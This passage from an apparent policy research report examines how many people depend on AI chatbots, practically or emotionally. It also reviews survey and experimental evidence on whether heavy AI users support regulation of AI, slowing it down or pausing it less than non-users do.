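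Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Chatbot use is more common in some other countries than in the United States. In Singapore, 64% of 3,713 residents aged 21 and over used chatbots in late 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*).

### Work and study

In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI in their jobs every day and 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported shares of 10% and 23% a year earlier. Gallup asks about AI in general, so its figures include tools other than chatbots.

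Daily use is concentrated in a few industries. It reaches 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

Employees who use AI at work tend to find it useful but not indispensable. In a May 2026 Gallup survey of employees whose organisations had adopted AI, about 65% said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation's work gets done. Most could presumably do their jobs without it, only more slowly. That would still be a real disadvantage, and it would grow if employers came to expect the faster pace.

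*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 undergraduates in which the share using ChatGPT for academic work had risen from 53% to 88% since 2024. The 88% includes both students who only check a definition and students who have used it for every essay this year.

### Emotional support and companionship

Emotional use is less common than practical use. In Pew's survey, 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 10% (about a fifth of chatbot users) for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Ngo reported that about one in five in Singapore sought personal advice from chatbots.

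*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites another national survey, in which about 25% of American users had turned to AI for emotional support, and reports from ChatGPT and Claude, in which emotional support made up only about 3% of conversations. The two figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts conversations. If a quarter of users sometimes seek emotional support and everyone uses chatbots equally often, emotional support would make up about 12% of the conversations of users who seek it. Most of these users would still be using chatbots mainly for other things.

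Some people use apps designed for companionship. Replika claims more than 42 million users worldwide, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month, according to Singapore Management University. More than half of Character.AI's users are under 24, and surveys of adults miss any who are under 18. Replika's total may include people who tried the app once and left.

General-purpose chatbots may produce more emotional reliance than companion apps do because far more people use them. Shi and colleagues argue that people often develop this reliance unintentionally. A worker asks for help with a tense email, starts complaining about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic answer. The next time something goes wrong, the worker may go straight to the chatbot. Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had first used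 chatbots for ordinary tasks. But everyone in that community had already taken an interest in AI companionship, so the analysis can't show how often ordinary users follow the same path.

### Whether use deepens dependence

A randomised trial can test whether using a chatbot changes people or whether certain people use it more. Shi, Fang and colleagues ran one with OpenAI and reported it in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). For 28 days, participants talked to ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a person.

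| Assigned topics | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Free choice | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

Participants who chose their own topics came closest to ordinary use. Only about 10% of their conversations were emotional, compared with 43% among those assigned personal topics, yet their willingness to choose a chatbot rose by almost as much. Their willingness to choose a person also fell, but the drop was not statistically distinguishable from the small one among people assigned non-personal topics. The non-personal conversations had almost no effect, so daily use alone does not seem to make people confide in a chatbot.

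Even brief contact with a chatbot can make people more willing to choose one over a stranger. In two laboratory experiments in the same paper, one using ChatGPT and the other Claude, researchers assigned participants to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

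The month-long trial has several weaknesses. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, mostly because others missed surveys or daily tasks. The three groups differed at the start, as the table shows, though the analysis adjusted for this. The researchers relied on what participants said they would do and did not track whom they actually turned to. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT.

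A larger problem for the argument from dependence is that people may be willing to confide in a chatbot without needing it. After a month of personal conversations, 72% of participants would still choose a person. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an account of earlier findings from the trial and a related study, does report greater dependence on ChatGPT among people who spent more time chatting. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily five minutes, so those prone to dependence may have chatted longer because of that tendency.

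*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* (Kim, 2026) summarises two studies that also link attachment to AI with use, though less conclusively. From a survey of 301 American adults, Kim concluded that people first used AI for practical purposes and felt close to it later. In a study that followed 234 university students in Singapore, habitual use predicted deepening attachment, and attachment grew faster among students who saw AI as humanlike. Kim's summary doesn't give the size of either effect. The American survey collected data at only one point in time, so it is weak evidence about which came first. The Singapore study is better evidence on that point, but something else, such as a stressful term, could have increased both use and attachment.

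Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a questionnaire to measure attachment to AI in five studies with 1,259 people in two countries. People who were more attached tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but also more satisfied with their lives. Kasturiratna and Hartanto suggested that the attachment may meet psychological needs. If so, some attached users would lose something that helps them if they lost access to AI.

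Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Those who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable measure. The study is therefore stronger evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely.

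### What people would give up to keep a chatbot

Payment experiments like those on TikTok and Instagram would measure dependence most directly. Subscriptions are a cruder measure. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The total includes business plans, which employers pay for, and OpenAI has not published the split.

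Subscriptions could overstate or understate dependence. People who cancel can still use the free version, so the fee reflects how much they value the upgrade, not how much they value having a chatbot at all. Many free users may rely heavily on ChatGPT without needing to pay. Subscribers would probably mind most if a pause delayed better models, since they already pay extra for more capable ones.

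Users' own accounts suggest that losing chatbots would affect most of them more practically than emotionally. In Pew's survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 8% said chatbots helped their happiness. Chatbots helped the relationships of 6% and hurt those of 7%, by their own account.

### Moving to another chatbot

If ChatGPT disappeared, most users could ask Gemini or Claude the same questions that afternoon, so someone can depend on chatbots without depending on ChatGPT. Many already use more than one. The shares of American adults who told Pew they used each of seven named chatbots add up to 116%, though only 49% use any chatbot, so on average each user has tried or regularly uses at least two.

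When one chatbot is removed, its users lose the difference in value between it and the next best one, plus the trouble of switching. If the person in the earlier example, who values a chatbot at $20 a month, finds a rival worth $17, they lose only $3 a month after switching, compared with $20 if every chatbot were removed. A ban on one product should provoke much less opposition than a ban on all of them, provided that users know about the alternatives and like them.

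Market shares show that people are willing to use ChatGPT's rivals, but not how many have switched. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Because the market was growing, ChatGPT could have lost share without losing any users. Faisal reported that its weekly users increased from more than 900 million in February 2026 to about 1.2 billion later that year.

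Switching chatbots is harder for some people than for others. A student who wants an essay outline can start again with another chatbot in minutes. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their marriage would have to leave behind the record of those conversations and ChatGPT's familiar manner. The GPT-4o protesters could have switched to newer models from OpenAI or its rivals, but they depended on that particular model. This makes them unusual among chatbot users, who mostly search for information and get help with work.

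### From 1.2 billion users to dependent users

Any estimate of the number of dependent users worldwide has to be rough. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, but some people are probably counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that, under a method OpenAI researchers described in 2025, a person counts twice if they have two accounts or visit from two devices without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses exactly this method.

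If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users worldwide behaved like the American chatbot users in Pew's survey, the number in each group would be roughly as follows. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

| Type of use | Share of US adults | Share of US chatbot users | Number if 1.2 billion people followed the US pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or more often | 24% | 49% | 590 million |
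| Several times a day or more | 16% | 33% | 390 million |
| Any use for emotional support | 10% | 20% | 240 million |
| Almost constantly | 4% | 8% | 100 million |
| Any use for companionship | 4% | 8% | 100 million |

Double counting inflates these numbers, but leaving out people who use only Gemini or another rival lowers them. The numbers are probably also too low because frequent use is more common among OpenAI's weekly users than among Pew's users, some of whom open a chatbot less than once a week. People in other countries may also use chatbots quite differently from Americans.

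Hundreds of millions of people plausibly depend on chatbots, if dependence includes a practical habit that would be a nuisance to break. Even if a quarter of OpenAI's total were duplicates, the same calculation would give nearly 300 million people who use ChatGPT several times a day. A good many of them, though not all, would probably feel a real loss without it.

The evidence does not show that hundreds of millions of people depend emotionally on chatbots. The estimate of 240 million includes anyone who seeks emotional support from a chatbot, even once a year. The 100 million who use one for companionship is a closer measure of dependence, though some of them could stop without much distress.

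The domestic numbers matter more for American politics. Of roughly 270 million adults in the United States, about 43 million use chatbots several times a day or more, and about 11 million use them for companionship. Most of the 43 million could switch if they lost their usual chatbot, and would face a serious loss only if a restraint made all chatbots unavailable or much worse.

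## How AI users and non-users answer polls on regulation and pace

If dependence on chatbots turns people against restraint, the heaviest AI users should already view it differently from people who never use AI. The clearest published comparison is the *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. It asked how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month and grouped them into non-users (never), light users (a few times at most), and heavy users (many times or almost every day). The question covered all kinds of AI, so some heavy users may rarely use a chatbot.

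Respondents also said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Group | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 67% in spring, 71% in summer | 18%, then 15% | 14%, then 13% |
| Light users | 70%, then 70% | 21%, then 21% | 8%, then 8% |
| Heavy users | 60%, then 63% | 34%, then 29% | 5%, then 6% |
| All adults | 65%, then 68% | 26%, then 22% | 8%, then 8% |

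Most heavy users want more regulation, and most of those who disagree think the government has done about the right amount. Few heavy users say it has done too much. Non-users are at least twice as likely to say so, perhaps because some of them dislike any government action.

Still, people who answered "about the right amount" were not asking for a binding limit on training stronger models, since the federal government had set none by mid-2026. In the summer, 35% of heavy users and 28% of non-users thought the government had done enough or too much. A difference in that direction is what we would expect if dependence erodes support, but it would have to be much larger to threaten the majority.

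### If everyone became a heavy user

In the summer, 21% of adults were non-users, 45% were light users and 34% were heavy users. Weighting each group's answer by its size gives back the national figure:

0.21 × 71% + 0.45 × 70% + 0.34 × 63% ≈ 68%

If every adult became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do now, 63% would say that the government had done too little, five points fewer than today. This assumes that heavy use causes the whole difference in answers. If heavy users already liked AI before they took it up, the drop would be smaller.

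The heavy group may be too broad, because it combines people who use AI almost every day, who may be more dependent, with people who use it less often. Annenberg does not publish their answers separately. If the less frequent heavy users answered as light users did, about 55% of the almost-daily users must have said "too little" in the summer for the heavy group to average 63%. The same calculation gives 53% for the spring. On these assumptions, a country made up entirely of almost-daily users would still have a narrow majority for more regulation.

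Dependent users may be an even smaller group. Suppose that 5% of adults depend on a chatbot, that all of them are heavy users, and that only 30% of them want more regulation. About 69% of the remaining heavy users would then have to want more regulation to produce the published average, which is almost the same share as among light users. The Annenberg figures therefore can't show whether there is a small group of dependent people who strongly resist regulation.

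### How certain the gap is

The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users comes from comparing 253 non-users with 483 heavy users. Annenberg weights its respondents to match the adult population, which makes the estimates less precise. The summer survey's design effect, which measures this loss of precision, was 1.67, so 253 non-users provide about as much information as 150 people in a simple random sample.

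For two groups with shares *p₁* and *p₂* and sizes *n₁* and *n₂*, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × √( 1.67 × [ *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂* ] )

The gap between heavy users and non-users on "too little" is not distinguishable from zero in either wave. In one wave, 71% of 253 respondents and 63% of 483 gave that answer. That is a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of 9.1, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to 17 points. In the spring wave, the gap was 7 points with a margin of 10.1, which reflects a sample of only 195 non-users and the design effect of 1.68 given in Annenberg's report on that wave.

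The table below shows other, more informative comparisons, using the same formula and assuming that the design effect for the whole sample also holds within each group.

| Heavy users compared with | Answer | Spring gap | Summer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Too little | −7 ± 10.1 | −8 ± 9.1 |
| Light users | Too little | −10 ± 7.2 | −7 ± 7.4 |
| Everyone else | Too little | −9 ± 6.8 | −7 ± 6.9 |
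| Non-users | About the right amount | +16 ± 8.7 | +14 ± 7.7 |
| Non-users | Too much | −9 ± 6.7 | −7 ± 6.0 |

Heavy users are clearly more likely than non-users to think the government has done about the right amount. They are probably also a little less likely than everyone else to say it has done too little, though in the summer the difference was only just outside the margin of error, and the published percentages are rounded. The summer wave is not an independent test, because most of the same people answered both times. If Annenberg happened to recruit unusual heavy users in the spring, most of them were still in the sample in the summer.

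Opinion differs much more by party than by AI use. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little. Both parties had nearly the same share of heavy users (33% and 34%), so party cannot explain why heavy users differ from everyone else. Age might explain part of the difference, since people aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users (46%) and the least likely to say "too little" (64%). But adults under 30 were the next most likely to be heavy users and the most likely to say "too little" (74%).

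### Optimistic users who still want rules

Heavy users are far more hopeful about AI than non-users. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. A Navigator Research poll also found that daily and weekly users viewed AI far more favourably than other people did. The 25-point gap in pessimism is much larger than the eight-point gap on regulation, which suggests that people's opinion of AI alone doesn't determine their support for regulation.

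Annenberg's more detailed questions suggest why it didn't. Heavy users are much more positive about AI's benefits to people. In the spring, 72% expected it to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users, and the two groups were similarly divided over education in the summer. But they are about equally pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Among heavy users, 57% expected AI to harm employment and 69% expected it to harm privacy and data security, compared with 58% and 68% of non-users. Someone can believe that AI will help cure diseases and still want a law to stop it from leaking their medical records.

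Those worries concern regulation in general and may not lead anyone to support a limit on frontier AI. Such a limit would probably need a federal law, so views on who should regulate AI are more relevant. In the spring, 57% of heavy users wanted the federal government to take the lead, compared with 38% of non-users, who were more often unsure.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar mixture of use and worry. In July 2026 researchers surveyed 5,154 adults, 27% of whom used AI every day. Of these daily users, 48% were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use AI. Someone who has to use AI at work might count as a heavy user in every survey and still be glad to see it slowed down.

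In the same survey, 59% of all adults wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share of Republicans who were confident that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% in late 2024 to 56%. Yet 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, not far below the 62% of Democrats who did. Many Republicans probably both have confidence in AI and want it strictly regulated.

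Breaking down the Rutgers regulation question by AI use would give a more precise comparison than Annenberg's. If the design effect were similar, the margin of error on the gap between daily users and everyone else would be about four points. But Rutgers drew its sample from volunteers in online panels, who may be unusually comfortable with technology.

Heavy users have also joined the opposition to data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Between Annenberg's spring and summer waves, the share of heavy users who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 48% to 60%, and strong opposition rose from 27% to 41%. Opposition among non-users rose by about as much, from 53% to 64%. Some people changed groups between the waves, so the heavy users in the two waves are not exactly the same people. Even so, heavy use did not stop people from joining a rapid shift against facilities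 that AI companies need in order to grow.

Opposition to data centres is only indirect evidence of views on frontier AI. A resident may oppose a nearby data centre because of noise or electricity prices but be happy for a company to build it in another state. Few respondents are likely to be thinking about the chatbot they use. If they came to believe that fewer data centres would make ChatGPT slower or more expensive, heavy users might become less opposed.

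### Questions about pace, pauses and superintelligence

Annenberg asked only about regulation in general. Pollsters who ask about pace or a pause rarely break down the answers by AI use, though simple arithmetic can sometimes recover part of that breakdown.

In the Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that only 2% of adults thought AI was advancing too slowly, while 24% used chatbots every day. Even if all of that 2% were daily users, they would make up only one in twelve daily users. The rest thought the pace was too fast or about right, or weren't sure. Daily users could still differ from other people in how they divide among those three answers.

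AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A similar calculation gives the minimum support among heavy users. If they make up 34% of likely voters, as they did of adults in Annenberg's summer survey, then at least 59% of them wanted an off switch, because 20 of the 34 points would remain even if all of the 14% who did not ask for one were heavy users. The real share is almost certainly higher. But an off switch is easy to support, because it doesn't affect users until someone uses it.

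The most direct evidence on a pause comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults from late September to early October. The Future of Life Institute published the results. Respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI and could support more than one. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology was safe.

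Bryson Gillette ranked the three most popular approaches for each level of use:

| Use of AI tools | Most popular | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Heavy regulation | Immediate pause | Regulation like software |
| Once or twice | Heavy regulation | Immediate pause | Regulation like pharmaceuticals |
| Monthly | Heavy regulation | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Regulation like software |
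| Weekly | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Heavy regulation | Regulation like software |
| Daily | Regulation like software | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Heavy regulation |

The pause drops out of the top three among people who use AI at least monthly, and the lightest of the three kinds of regulation comes first among daily users. This is the best sign so far that users are less keen on measures that would stop development, as the argument from dependence predicts. But a ranking can exaggerate a small difference. If 70% of monthly users supported software-style regulation and 69% supported a pause, the pause would disappear from the table.

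Bryson Gillette also found that 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. The three most popular approaches among daily users were all forms of regulation, and each had at least as much support. Some people probably supported both regulation and unrestricted development. They may have liked the sound of each option as it came up, which is a reason not to read firm policy views into either figure.

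Respondents were more cautious when they had to choose a single position. The survey described "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. Of all adults, 64% thought it should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette called this group "not bought in". Only 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

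Of the 16% of adults who were bought in, 42% used AI every day, which is about 7% of all adults. Of those who were not bought in, 27% had never used AI. Still, most daily users were probably not bought in. If a fifth of adults used AI every day at the time, about a third of daily users were bought in, and the other two-thirds wanted more caution or had no clear position.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing AI separately from support for banning its most advanced forms, using a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted between May and July 2023. Three questions covered campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The questions about bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. The study also scored each person's exposure to AI from 0 (never) to 5 (daily),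 averaging how often they encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI.

Bullock and colleagues found that people with more exposure were less supportive of slowing AI. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and income, support was 0.16 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. If the relationship is a straight line, that implies an average score on the survey's seven-point scale of about 5.0 for people with no exposure and about 4.1, just above the neutral midpoint of 4, for people with daily exposure.

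With the same adjustments, exposure had no clear link to support for bans. The questions about bans mostly concerned systems that did not exist, which may explain why the stronger measure divided people less. A person who uses ChatGPT at work might worry that a slowdown would affect it, but see no such threat in a ban on machines smarter than people. This is consistent with users reacting to what they think a restraint will take away from them. However, Bullock and colleagues did not ask about that, and their figures come from a time when few people used chatbots every day.

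### Experience, knowledge and trust

Users may differ from non-users because they trust AI more, know more about it, or have found it useful. The correlational studies point mainly to trust.

When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself, the link between exposure and opposition to slowing AI disappeared. People who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less willing to slow AI, while people who trusted the government were more willing. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. Each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with about half a standard deviation more support for slowing AI, roughly three times the size of the original link with exposure.

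The disappearance has two possible explanations. Using AI might lead people to trust it, which might then make them less willing to slow it down. Alternatively, people who already trusted AI might be quicker to try it, and exposure might have no effect of its own. Either explanation would produce the same results in a single survey, but only the first gives reason to expect support for slowing AI to weaken as use spreads.

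*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 1,330 American adults whether they supported or opposed the further development of AI. Users of tools such as ChatGPT were 0.86 points more supportive than non-users on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to science and innovation. That adjustment should have removed some of the difference between enthusiasts and everyone else, but the researchers did not adjust for age, and young people used chatbots more.

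AI use was much less strongly linked to worry. Palm and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about eight possible outcomes of AI, including job losses, robot carers and attempts to influence an election with fake photos and audio clips. Users were only 0.26 points less concerned on a similar scale. In 2024, then, users were clearly more willing to let development continue but only slightly less worried about its outcomes. Some of them might still have accepted a slower pace, since supporting further development does not mean supporting a fast pace.

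Knowledge of AI seems to move opinion in the opposite direction from use. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do and divided them by score. Among high scorers, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. High scorers used AI about as much as adults overall, so avoiding it does not explain their caution. However, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

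Using AI often does not appear to teach people much about it. When Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for all respondents. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Daily users may therefore share the confidence of Bryson Gillette's self-described experts but lack the knowledge that makes high scorers cautious.

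The link between knowledge and support for regulation also appears outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who knew more about AI agreed more strongly that it needed regulation, as did people who thought it risky. Unlike Bullock and colleagues, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology companies. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and someone who trusts Google may well agree while opposing a rule that would slow Google down.

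Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who expected AI to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Many dependent users presumably expect AI to affect them, but they could be thinking of their jobs rather than of losing their chatbot.

### The cost that pollsters leave out

None of the surveys above mentioned that respondents might lose something they use under a restraint. Some people may support a restraint only until they learn what they would lose, so the small gaps between users and non-users could widen once they knew.

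Naming other trade-offs does change answers. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people that the AI governance nonprofit Fathom conducted in late January and early February 2026. Nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI at least weekly. Respondents first rated principles for a good future with AI, then reconsidered those principles alongside trade-offs such as legal liability for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. That 13-point drop is larger than the gap between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users on whether the government has done too little.

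Not every principle lost support in this way. Fathom concluded that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities even when respondents were told the trade-offs. However, the costs that Axios mentions would fall on companies and taxpayers, and a respondent who accepts more lawsuits against OpenAI might still object to going without ChatGPT for a month.

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature contributes to the choice. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other features.

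Researchers could add a fourth feature, the policy's effect on chatbots people already use. Depending on the version, these would carry on as normal, receive no upgrades for two years, or be unavailable for a month. If the missing upgrades barely affected heavy users' choices but the month without a chatbot outweighed 12 points of safety, then heavy users would be defending the chatbot they have and would offer little opposition to a pause on training. If missing upgrades put them off as much as the month without a chatbot, campaigners could not win them over just by promising to keep today's chatbots running.

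## Whether using a chatbot changes views on limits

Heavy AI users support regulation slightly less than other people do. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) notes, about its own comparison of users and non-users, that a survey taken at one time cannot separate a treatment effect, in which use changes opinion, from a selection effect, in which users already differed from non-users. Adjusting for traits such as age or income corrects only for differences that the pollster measured.

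### Who takes up chatbots first

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, found that younger and less experienced workers took up ChatGPT faster, while women and lower earners were less likely to use it. Such differences alone can create a gap in opinion between users and non-users. In a British sample from 2023, women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to want government limits on some forms of AI. If two-thirds of users were men but only half of non-users were, users would be almost two points less supportive of limits even if using chatbots changed nobody's views. Pollsters can easily correct for sex, but it is harder to correct for traits like curiosity about gadgets.

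Enthusiasts also tend to adopt chatbots first, so the gap between users' and non-users' support for limits can change as use spreads, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical example, the first 20% of adults to use chatbots are enthusiasts, and half of them support limits. Support is 65% among the next 30% of adults and 75% among the remaining half. While only the enthusiasts use chatbots, support is 50% among users and 71% among non-users. After the second group joins them, the figures are 59% and 75%. Support has risen in both groups and the gap has narrowed, but national support has stayed at 67%. A pollster who surveyed only users might wrongly conclude that chatbots were making people more cautious.

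Surveying the same people before and after they start using a chatbot avoids this problem. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,899 people in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024, when 20% had used it. Among those who had been unsure about AI in healthcare, the odds of coming to see it as beneficial were about three times as high for ChatGPT users as for non-users. But the users had chosen to try ChatGPT, and something else between the surveys, such as reading an encouraging article, might have led them both to try it and to view medical AI more favorably.

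Studies of this kind are still uncommon. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) called for investment in tracking opinion over time because there was so little data of this kind. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice in 2026, so it could now add some by examining how views changed among those who became heavy users in between.

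### The British ChatGPT experiment

Random assignment deals with selection directly, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports such an experiment, run in July 2023 on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT on three work tasks and told the other 537 not to use it.

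The participants first improved a badly spelled, hostile email about a workplace dispute. They then judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the third task, they answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school admission test. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes, and the best performers earned a bonus.

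| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use it | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (± 5.9) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (± 6.1) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (± 5.7) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (± 6.1) |
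| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (± 4.7) |
| I am likely to lose my job within five years for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (± 3.5) |

Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI and less willing to limit it, with no clear effect on fears for their jobs. They had registered a prediction that it would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

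Using ChatGPT also made participants more favourable to some social policies. On a five-point scale, support for government-provided retraining was 0.21 points higher in the group that used it. Support for a job guarantee and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed was 0.14 and 0.13 points higher, respectively, though chance could more easily explain those two results. The journal version, *Rage against the machine* (2025), therefore emphasises retraining and similar help for workers.

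The researchers' explanation is that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but worried about others who might not. They arrived at this explanation after registering their predictions, so the experiment suggested it without testing it. The participants' written comments fit it only loosely. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about helping displaced workers and slightly more about what AI still couldn't do. They gave as much space as the other group to safety and ethics. (The researchers had to discard 37 comments from the ChatGPT group because ChatGPT had probably written them.)

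### What the experiment means for dependence

This result considerably strengthens the case that chatbots will erode support for restraint. A single session lowered support for limits by about eight points, and selection cannot explain the drop. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for years has far more opportunity to change their mind.

58% of those who had just used ChatGPT still wanted limits. They were also more supportive of retraining, so they hadn't turned against government action in general. Even if the effect lasted, it would be modest nationally. By the earlier calculation, if daily use doubled from 24% of American adults and support for limits fell 8.3 points among the new daily users, national support would fall by about two points.

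The effect probably doesn't keep growing with every session. In Annenberg's summer survey, non-users and heavy users also differed by eight points on whether the government had done too little, though many heavy users must have had hundreds of sessions. The countries and questions differ, so the match could be a coincidence. But if each session had lowered support by close to eight points, heavy users would be overwhelmingly against regulation.

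The experiment also did not create dependence. Nobody told the participants that limits would mean losing ChatGPT, and only 30% of them used it at least once a week. The drop in the share who saw AI as a serious threat suggests a different mechanism, in which people worry less about AI after it helps them with an email. Haslberger and colleagues did not test whether the change in perceived danger caused the change in support for limits. If it did, new evidence of danger might restore support among these users, who would doubt that limits were needed, but promising to keep existing chatbots running would not.

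The experiment is limited evidence about 2026. ChatGPT was new at the time, and most participants were new to it. They gave their views straight after the tasks, so the effect may have worn off within a week. The sample was two-thirds male, and about four in five had degrees. Participants could have taken the statement about limiting "some forms of AI" to mean facial recognition as easily as frontier models. Even the group that worked without ChatGPT knew the study was about it. The researchers had tried out a third group that was told nothing about AI, but dropped it because its answers were poorer and many members used ChatGPT anyway.

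Opinion may also respond differently once AI affects more jobs. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) notes that people may feel more personally at risk as companies use AI more widely, which the researchers plan to study.

### Smaller and longer experiments

A smaller experiment also found that using a chatbot reduced fear, but it found less effect on broader views. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports on 220 people who were assigned in April 2023 either to have a short conversation with a chatbot or to have none. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. It also reduced fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and it did not change people's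 hopes for AI's benefits to society.

Frontier AI is among the most speculative of these topics, so the result gives some reason to doubt that a pleasant chat changes views on a pause. But the sample of 220 people was small. If the researchers had split them evenly and asked a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 13 points, too wide to reliably detect an effect like the eight-point one in the British experiment.

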